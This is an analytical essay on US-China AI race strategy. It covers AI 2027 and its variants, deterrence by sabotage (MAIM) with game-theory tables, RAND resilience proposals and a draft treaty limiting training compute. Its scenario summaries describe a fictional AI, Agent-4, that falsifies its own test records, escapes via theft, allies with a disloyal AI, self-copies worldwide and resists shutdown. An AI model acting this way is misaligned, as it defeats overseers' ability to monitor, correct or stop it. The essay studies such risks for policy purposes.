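The theft is one of the more plausible steps in the scenario. Writers who disagree about a national project mostly agree that AI companies cannot keep out a determined state, and Lifland and colleagues still think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The theft also doesn't have to achieve much, since China still moves at half speed afterwards because it lacks compute.

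It is less clear that ten people would decide. Before the vote, Congress has issued subpoenas, the public has turned against OpenBrain, and foreign leaders are demanding a pause. A president could also make the decision himself, as he does with most later decisions in the slowdown ending. But a small group could plausibly decide before anyone else acted, since Congress would struggle to respond to a system that makes a year of progress in a week. The narrow vote isn't evidence of how likely each ending is, because the authors needed a decision that could go either way.

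A review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine* (2025) disputes the speed of events. In the supplementary forecasts, a superhuman coder makes AI research 5 times as fast. The reviewer expects 1.2 to 3 times, because researchers already have more ideas than they have compute to test, and hundreds of thousands of automated programmers would mostly add to the backlog. The recent estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is already well above the bottom of that range, before AI has fully replaced human programmers, but it doesn't show that larger speed-ups will follow.

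If the reviewer is right about compute, a two-month lead would represent much less progress, so losing it would matter less and the committee would give up less by slowing down. America's large share of the world's compute would matter more than a stolen model.

The reviewer also doubts that AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and finds the leaders' behaviour unrealistic. In the race ending, the committee is "jubilant" at the chance to beat China. The reviewer thinks great powers would be terrified by anything that threatened nuclear deterrence, and would want to verify each other's capabilities. This is a serious objection to how casually the president dismisses the risk of war. It is a weaker argument that the two countries would reach a deal, because the reviewer accepts that even the perception of a decisive advantage could start an arms race.

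### Three close competitors and a model that resists

*AI 2027* puts the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In a 2026 variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris, are only one month behind. The variant also changes what Agent-4 does when it expects humans to shut it down. In the original slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", which Kokotajlo admits was a flaw.

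Close competition pushes companies to release their models early. A NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software, causing four deaths in intensive care. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain uses 3%. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The White House orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other, and Agent-4 tampers with its own records to confuse the results. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

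By then Agent-4 has escaped. It handles much of OpenBrain's security, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it, and in China it forms an alliance with DeepCent's disloyal AI. It later copies itself to computers around the world, publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which accept.

The slowdown is harder in this version mainly because Agent-4 resists. The author, who signs as Steven, gives little weight to the extra pressure of competition because OpenBrain neglected safety even with a comfortable lead. Having several companies makes it easier for the United States to give up Agent-4, since it has Elara-3, a nearly comparable model that turns out to be mostly loyal. This advantage depends on a company near the front having succeeded at alignment, and Steven is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

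The final bargain resembles a game of chicken. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, yet they get 75% of the resources in space. If they care only about expected resources, any share above 10% is better for them than fighting. The United States and Elara-3 would probably win a war, so accepting 25% makes sense only if they think the losses from war would exceed 65% of the value of everything at stake. Leaders who care more about people alive today than about distant galaxies could easily think so. The disloyal systems expect to become irrelevant if they wait, which makes them more willing to risk war.

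The resulting treaty is also much more disruptive than the one in *AI 2027*. Making enough chips that can run only the treaty's AI takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, cut the cables that let the remaining chips train large models, and try to keep hidden compute below 5% of the total. They also need mass surveillance to look for biological weapons.

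Kokotajlo finds this sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, and says the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have followed. But he takes the sequence seriously because similar upheavals often happen in the project's tabletop exercises. Steven was surprised that the variant ended so much like the original. He borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after other endings ran into problems, and he isn't sure whether the similarity reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

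## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *AI 2027*, American officials plan attacks on Chinese data centres but treat them as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes threats of sabotage central. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they predicted that states would sabotage any project that could give a rival lasting dominance. They want governments to make that threat so clear that nobody starts such a project, and they call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

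### The reasoning behind MAIM

A state has reason to fear a rival that is approaching superintelligence. The rival could use the system to develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else's, perhaps even nuclear deterrents, or it could lose control of the system, which could then threaten every country.

The danger would rise sharply during what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and could set off an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a loss of control would be more likely then, because AI systems would be designing their successors with little human oversight. MAIM's supporters therefore mainly want to deter a recursion.

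They think states can already disrupt such a project. Developers train leading models on billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Developers' weak security lets foreign intelligence services follow their work, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by using time and money that it needs for the race.

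Sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. States would start with milder measures and climb an "escalation ladder", giving the rival several chances to stop.

Without further preparation, these incentives could lead to panicked attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain which projects they would attack, build data centres away from cities, and agree on ways to tell dangerous projects from consumer services. It also advises against protecting data centres so heavily that rivals think a government is preparing to seek dominance.

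### The game as a sequence

The tables used so far assume that both states choose at the same time. Under MAIM, one state reacts to what the other has done, so the order of moves matters. Here the United States is ahead:

- The United States holds back, and the balance of power survives.
- The United States bids for dominance, and China responds.
  - China accepts, and the United States dominates.
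  - China sabotages the project, and the United States responds.
    - The United States stops.
    - The United States retaliates, and the two countries go to war.

The payoffs below are invented. The two columns for China differ only in how bad American dominance would be.

| Outcome | United States | China, if war is worst | China, if domination is as bad as war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
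| The United States dominates | 10 | −20 | −50 |
| The United States stops after sabotage | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| War | −50 | −50 | −50 |

We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. After an attack, the United States gets −2 by stopping and −50 by retaliating, so it stops. China foresees this and would sabotage a bid, since −1 is better than either −20 or −50. The United States foresees the sabotage, so it holds back and gets 0. Deterrence works under both rankings, and no attack occurs.

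But China may not be sure that the United States would stop. If war is the worst outcome, China should sabotage a bid only if it thinks retaliation is less than 39% likely. The United States can exploit this by promising in advance to retaliate, because a China that believes the promise will accept American dominance. The confrontation then resembles chicken, because each side gains by convincing the other that it won't yield. The United States may also doubt China's threat, and it should make its bid unless it thinks sabotage is at least 83% likely.

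If domination is as bad for China as war, China should sabotage a bid for dominance unless retaliation is certain. That makes the threat much more believable, but it also gives China a reason to sabotage a project before it knows whether the project is a bid. Suppose China is watching a suspicious project, expects a 30% chance of retaliation, and will have no later chance to act. If war is worse than domination, China should sabotage the project once it thinks the project is at least 79% likely to be a bid. If domination is as bad as war, 31% is enough, even though the project is then probably harmless.

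In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that MAIM requires China to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer giving up some AI development to war with China. Since either country could take the lead, each government needs both preferences. MAIM therefore works best when each state fears domination nearly as much as war, which is also when each is most tempted to attack early.

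The state that stops must also have some assurance that its rival will stop. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, backing down would leave the United States facing Chinese domination. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate in that case, but that a China frightened enough to attack would likely accept limits on its own AI.

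### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A state could hold off striking because enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance, because a rival with superintelligence could prevent further sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says MAIM reverses the Cold War logic. Nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

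Wildeford and Delaney list other differences between nuclear deterrence and deterrence by sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see where it came from, and retaliation would almost certainly succeed. AI progress is gradual and may be hidden, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't have to meet the conditions for retaliation because it relies on pre-emption. A state would disable a rival's project to remove a danger, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of sabotage could deter a project even if nobody would ever learn who was responsible.

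But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Secrecy also conflicts with the escalation ladder, because a mild attack can't serve as a warning if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault or blames another country. An open attack would be a clearer warning but would put the victim's government under more pressure to respond.

### Whether a rival would feel threatened enough to attack

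Delaney divides the prediction into three steps. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. These numbers are personal judgements, and the six-month test may exclude MAIM's best outcome, in which the threat works without an attack.

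Fearon and Mazarr give reasons to doubt the first step. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that a defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and vary its procedures, while the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need validation, and factories would still need time to make new products, so no single moment would give one country control of the world.

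Wildeford and Delaney add that China could stay close by stealing American models. A commenter on their article defended MAIM by replying that theft is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft may calm fears of domination, but it doesn't reduce the danger of losing control of AI, and could increase it by giving a second country a powerful system to rush.

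Hendrycks and Khoja respond that today's small gap is not reassuring, because a recursion could quickly widen it. They also point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Governments will therefore probably have plans for sabotage, but political leaders would still have to approve an attack that could start a war. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

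Leaders who did feel threatened might still hold back from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer an uncertain risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. According to Delaney, Washington might also dismiss a real threat as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

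The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, just as they accepted a form of nuclear deterrence that would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms can change that much, but MAIM depends on their changing on both sides before the crisis. If only China regarded a large American training run as an act of war, Washington would see Chinese sabotage as an unprovoked attack on private companies.

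### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Rehman and colleagues doubted that either country could carry out the threat. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that expects only a limited attack has less reason to stop its project.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise predicts that sabotage would delay a project rather than end it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is also spread across different organisations and sites, which makes it harder for an attack to reach all of it.

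Even a small chance of surviving sabotage can justify a bid for superintelligence. In the example, the United States gains 10 if its bid succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. Even if China is certain to use sabotage, the United States should make the bid if it has more than a 17% chance of succeeding anyway. If success is worth 100, a 2% chance is enough. So the more valuable superintelligence seems, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter a bid.

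A sequential game like the one above always has an equilibrium, although some critics argue that MAIM has no stable one because the prize is so large. In that equilibrium, states may race and sabotage each other. MIRI reports that this was common in tabletop exercises, where covert sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either. Root's model gives a similar result. One version of the objection treats the prize as infinite, which also ignores the chance that the winner loses control. If an American bid that got through had a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control as bad as war, it would be worth 4 instead of 10, and the United States would need a 33% chance of getting through.

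Deterrence also depends on how much a state loses if its bid fails. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. If those losses are equal, the state loses nothing more by trying, so any chance of success makes a bid worthwhile. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project.

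MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Threats of punishment could extend to targets unrelated to AI. They would be stronger deterrents, but would also be more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow its research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. If it rejected talks and inspections after several milder attacks, others would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures. MAIM could plausibly gain time this way, but the case for stability is weaker, because a determined state would have hardened its project by then and its rivals would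 be considering a larger attack.

### Telling a bid for dominance from ordinary AI

Deterrence also requires a state to be safer when it holds back. If China attacks harmless projects too, restraint offers less protection. In the example, the United States holds back when it thinks China is at least 83% likely to respond to a bid with sabotage. If China attacks half the time even when the United States holds back, the threshold rises to 92%.

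AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. A country that stockpiles chips might be close to superintelligence or building a national cloud service. A better algorithm could matter more than extra hardware and be much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

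Even good spies might be too slow, and a government that knew this would be tempted to attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, might attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think better communication and inspections would reduce the danger. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They are right that governments might attack without adopting the MAIM doctrine. But a doctrine that treats attacks as legitimate makes it easier to act on a mistaken report, so it could do harm if governments adopted the threats before the inspections.

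Choosing a red line, the point at which a state would attack, raises a similar difficulty. MAIM's supporters would draw it at fully autonomous AI research. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a developer could keep taking small steps without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. AI can contribute substantially while people still run the research, as in the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimate at Anthropic. By the time the research is fully autonomous, it may be too late to respond.

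Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts also enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" behaviour. If statements don't make the line clear, they say, a rival could learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed it.

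In the power grid example, a country can easily stay far from the red line by leaving the grid alone. But to stay well short of autonomous research, it would have to give up coding tools and other products with large commercial value. Vague red lines are therefore more likely to deter a sudden, obvious push for superintelligence than steady commercial progress towards it.

### From sabotage threats to verified limits

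Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar scenario, Threat of Sabotage, in which countries slow their AI development without a treaty because they fear interference. This can last only if each state can detect and stop a secret project within the project's breakout time, the time it needs to exceed permitted capabilities. If detection takes three months, a decision one month and sabotage another month, the threat works against a project that needs six months to break out but fails against one that needs four.

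States could make the arrangement more stable by letting each other see more or by lengthening the breakout time. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed countries to fly over one another's territory and observe military activity. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, countries reduced their fleets, partly by destroying existing ships. The equivalent for AI would be to open data centres to monitoring and dismantle some data centres and chip factories.

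The scenario also depends on AI projects being secure enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but open enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage them. Aschenbrenner's national project would be much more secure than that. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't have to resort to physical attacks.

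*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war in this scenario as high, as it does for a national project, but rates the risk of losing control as only medium because development would be slower. Barnett and Scher hope that an agreement with verification would replace the threats, which they see as safer than continuing to rely on sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a similar transition. They argue that wary rivals wouldn't accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and respond to them. Sabotage could be the penalty for a violation, and the fear of mistaken attacks would give both governments a reason to accept inspections. MAIM would only need to prevent a disaster for some years while the governments built a more reliable system.

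This reasoning is strongest if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement needs penalties. In an assurance game, threats could make matters worse, since each side may see the other's preparations for an attack as evidence that it wants to win.

A threatened state could also hide its project instead of accepting inspections. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation. They admit this is risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. A state with no plans to bid for dominance has a good reason to prefer inspections, because they help it avoid a mistaken attack, while a state that wants to keep that option open has a reason to hide. Even a state with no such plans may hesitate to accept inspections, because the information that reassures a rival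 could also help the rival choose targets.

MIRI considers the argument circular because governments would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Satellites and spies partly solve this problem, since satellites can find large data centres and spies can gather other evidence. But AI Frontiers expects China to find it easier to spy on American companies than the United States does on Chinese ones. China might therefore be able to make precise threats while the United States still had to guess.

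Even with better intelligence, inspectors would struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make the two visibly different, for example with separate hardware. That could help inspectors identify a weapon, but a civilian model that automates AI research could be just as threatening.

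MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres. Rivals could then see a violation more easily and would have longer to respond, though countries would lose some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that transparency could help states commit to earlier red lines. *AI 2040* combines threats with a treaty more directly by letting each state destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down.

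The transition is most plausible while AI still needs large, visible data centres and before anyone has carried out a serious attack. After an attack, the victim would have more reason to hide and disperse its computers, which would make later inspections harder. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND would rely on resilience instead of threats.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing might not satisfy Russia. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it cannot compete in AI. A deal that only banned bids for dominance would also leave the economic incentive to race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that two countries that no longer feared each other could still rush to build superintelligence and lose control of it.

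## Strategies that make coming second survivable

A state could prepare for its rival to win the race by making sure that second place would not mean conquest or ruin, instead of threatening sabotage to stop the rival from winning. Several recent proposals, most of them from RAND, take this approach. They seek neither an outright American victory nor an end to the race.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

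Frelinger and Mueller worry about a race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their alternative, AGI Rideout, draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack can still strike back afterwards, so its commanders don't have to launch on a warning that may be false.

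Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI companies, data centres and supplies harder to disrupt. It would also learn to counter new AI-enabled military threats quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave future leaders as many options as possible.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review on a blog, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. They also identify five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI: the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals won't attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be about a third.

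The reviewer sees a contradiction in the plan for an intelligence centre. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet they expect the centre to notice dangerous military uses of AI in time to respond. But a mistake would do much less harm under Rideout than under MAIM. A government that wrongly thought China was building a new weapon would waste money on a countermeasure under Rideout, whereas under MAIM it might bomb a harmless data centre.

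Another advantage of resilience over threats of retaliation is that measures such as backup data centres help even when the attacker is unknown. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a state may not know who carried out a cyberattack, an assassination or an act of sabotage, and so may not know whom to punish.

The cost of these measures is less clear. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly call Rideout relatively cheap, but the reviewer expects backup systems, dispersed data centres and new agencies to be expensive and to slow innovation. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that protection could instead make a country more competitive. If AI accidents become routine, a country that handles them slightly better could build up a decisive advantage over time. That supports spending on protection against common failures, but not necessarily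 on hardening data centres against a foreign attack that may never come.

### Reassurance between rivals

Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. Its most important part is resilience, which covers AI data centres as well as power grids, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for the public. The United States would also keep the ability to retaliate by many means, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

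Mazarr also proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks promises could be a basis for further steps, such as cooperating against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather more intelligence on AI abroad and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

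Both countries could follow this strategy if each wanted only to stay roughly level, but they would be racing again if each insisted on a small lead. Even two countries that wanted parity might struggle to show that they did, because investment meant to keep up looks much like investment meant to win.

The promise to give up sabotage would also favour whichever country was ahead, because it would remove an obstacle for a leader that planned to dominate its rival. The laggard would therefore need some other protection against domination before it could safely make the promise.

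In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat stability between states as one of two conditions for benefiting from AI. The other is that people have institutions and technology that let them live alongside advanced AI while keeping meaningful control over their own lives. The two conditions depend on each other, since governments can't build such institutions during a conflict.

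This gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate even if neither trusts the other's intentions. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for a Fudan University research centre, highlights the two countries' shared interest in remaining able to determine their own course. The translation shows that the idea has some appeal among Chinese researchers, but it is little evidence of what Beijing would accept.

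### How a better second place changes the game

In the RAND model of the race, *B* is what a country receives if its rival reaches AGI first. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but that matters less when losing is more bearable. In the table, *B* rises while the other values stay the same as in the earlier example: a first-mover payoff of 100, a shared danger of 10, and a 30% chance of winning for a country that holds back while its rival races.

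| *B* | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Danger needed for an assurance game | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Above 16 | No amount is enough |
| 60 | 78 | 80 | 70 | 62 | Above 8 | 80% |
| 80 | 84 | 90 | 80 | 76 | Above 4 | 40% |

Once *B* passes 50, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which a country does better to show restraint if its rival does too. At 60, a country should show restraint only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. If the rival is already racing, the country does better to race too at every value of *B* in the table, so resilience can't end a race by itself.

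A better second place would be worth having even if both countries still raced. Raising *B*, the payoff for coming second, from 20 to 60 would increase each country's expected payoff from 50 to 70. A government can improve its own second place by strengthening its defences, which doesn't rely on the winner's word. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could also improve second place for China, but only if the United States kept it.

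The two countries may not prepare equally well. Suppose the United States raises its payoff from coming second to 60 while China's stays at 20. The United States now has the preferences of a player in an assurance game, but China still prefers to race whatever the United States does. Knowing this, the United States races as well.

American defences could change China's choice by lowering the value of winning. If part of the prize is power over the United States, and strong defences reduce the value of winning from 100 to 60, China would also be in an assurance game. The effect would be smaller if China mainly wanted AGI for new medicines and industries, because American defences wouldn't make those less valuable.

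### Why AGI might not bring dominance

Resilience can help only if the winner's advantage has limits. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the winner would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. That would require AGI to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which may sometimes be impossible.

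Stokes identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance of power. The most obvious is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. Mazarr gives a reason to expect these gains to be uneven: more intelligence won't bring proportionate progress in biology and scientific discovery, because both involve so many interacting causes and so much chance.

AGI could also give its owner influence over the global information environment. But governments can block foreign services, as China already does, so much of the contest would be for influence in other countries. New military capabilities are the most frightening of the five mechanisms. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, these capabilities could help the leader win a limited war or pressure smaller states, but would not let it safely invade its main rival.

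The other two mechanisms, large-scale loss of control and AGI's political after-effects, could both hurt the leader. The first country to automate most office work might also be the first to face mass unemployment. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and protect social cohesion.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these unimportant, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it. Katzke and Futerman make much the same argument against racing.

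Some of CNAS's recommendations would make second place more survivable for the United States but not for China. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, which would raise the American *B*. He also wants to keep American technology from helping China's AI development, which would lower China's *B* and so give China more reason to race. And he recommends a simulation of how and at what stage Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. Such plans would be hard to combine with Mazarr's promise not to attack.

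### Whether resilience can keep pace with an intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Tan's essay for the Lowy Institute goes further, saying the winner's monopoly would last almost infinitely and be "fatal for the loser". On these views, a lead of only a few months could settle the contest. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 advances so quickly that a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

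If winning is very valuable, better defences may barely affect the game. With a shared danger of 10, the game becomes an assurance game only if the difference in value between first and second place falls below 50, however large the prize is. If winning is worth 1,000, second place has to be worth more than 950.

An early lead can fade or grow. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts a world where rivals catch up by investing and imitating with one where the leader becomes permanently entrenched. In the second world, better AI leads to wider use, and the leader reinvests the proceeds in still better AI. For example, if a country starts 20% ahead and grows by 30% a year while its rival grows by 15%, its economy will be about four times the rival's after ten years. Even if the rival survived an attack in the first year, it might have little influence by the tenth.

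The most serious objection in *Analytical Evaluation Report* is that riding out the transition could "merely postpone strategic irrelevance", because AGI might improve itself, whereas nuclear weapons don't. Much of the resilience a country needs is also slow to build. A company can fix faulty software overnight, but a country needs years to strengthen its power grid or disperse its data centres. It would have to do most of this work before the intelligence explosion, without knowing what weapons the explosion would produce.

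Second place could be survivable if AI progress is gradual, which would give the follower time to copy the leader and adapt. It could also be survivable if progress is sudden but nuclear deterrents continue to work, because a country with a working deterrent could lose badly in trade and technology without fearing invasion. If progress were sudden and AI could disarm a nuclear power, resilience would probably achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy doesn't require certainty about either point, but it makes much more sense for someone who shares Fearon's view of nuclear weapons than for someone who shares Aschenbrenner's.

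### How China might read American defences

The reviewer in *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see hardened data centres as preparation for a bid to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against heavy protection for the same reason. If American data centres became impossible to sabotage, China might lose its last way of stopping an American victory. If this reduced China's second-mover payoff from 20 to −20, the shared danger would have to exceed 24, instead of 16, for China to be in an assurance game.

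The Cold War offers a partial guide. Protected missiles made a first strike less tempting for the other side, but defences for cities were more worrying, because a country that could block a counterattack weakened by its first strike might be more willing to attack. The two superpowers restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A large data centre is hard to classify as either kind of system, since it may run the systems that defend a country and also train the AI system that would let that country dominate.

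China has little reason to fear better cybersecurity in American hospitals or a plan to restore electricity after an attack, so these measures would be a better place to begin building resilience than hidden data centres. Even they could look threatening as part of a much larger programme, because a society that can absorb retaliation risks less by starting a war.

Mazarr recommends both hiding parts of the AI infrastructure and being more open about American intentions. A government could publish its military doctrine while keeping the location of some computers secret, but the secrecy would make the doctrine harder to believe and a later treaty harder to verify. That is a considerable drawback for a strategy meant to keep options open.

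### What resilience does about loss of control

Preparation could limit the damage from some AI accidents. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players wanted stronger infrastructure, faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan before a crisis began. Such measures could contain an escaped system that was still fairly weak.

However, making accidents less harmful may also make racing more attractive. In the example where *B* is 60 and the shared danger is 10, if better preparation cuts the danger to 6, racing alone is worth 82 and mutual restraint only 80, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Both countries are safer for any given choice, but each is now tempted to race. *B* would have to rise above 70 to remove the temptation.

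The idea of a survivable second place assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. If nobody controls a system far more capable than people, the country that came second has no special protection, and its nuclear weapons are unlikely to deter an AI that doesn't care about the cities they would destroy.

RAND's later strategy, Freedom of Action, addresses this danger more directly. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), its main recommendations include more AI safety research, emergency plans, ways to verify international agreements, and security agencies that understand AI. The strategy would keep several very different policies available, from American dominance or joint development with China to a verified global halt. If all attempts at prevention fail, a last resort is to build self-sustaining settlements that could survive AI-enabled threats.

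The best policy depends partly on how soon AI becomes too dangerous to justify its benefits, and on whether people and advanced AI can coexist. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only while the government can still act on it. A halt, for example, must begin before anyone builds a system that people cannot control, and RAND treats the timing of that danger as one of the main unknowns.

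## Halting superintelligence by treaty

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors a scenario called Off Switch and Halt, in which governments first create the ability to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world and decide later whether to use it. They can create this ability without knowing when AI will become too dangerous.

The off switch consists of laws, institutions and technical tools. Governments would need to know where AI chips are and what they are used for, have the legal power to shut a project down, and agree on who gives the order. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI could escape human control should want an off switch, because it would also help against terrorists.

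The halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. Once governments had contained the system, a pause of months or years would give them time to set up a moratorium, which could last decades or even centuries. They could also pause before anything went wrong.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a halt to superintelligence development as a draft treaty with 15 articles.

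### What the draft agreement would restrict

The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. A technical body would track chips and set detailed rules. In an emergency, it could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model.

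| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at about a twentieth of the computation that *AI 2027* estimates for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for products such as self-driving cars.

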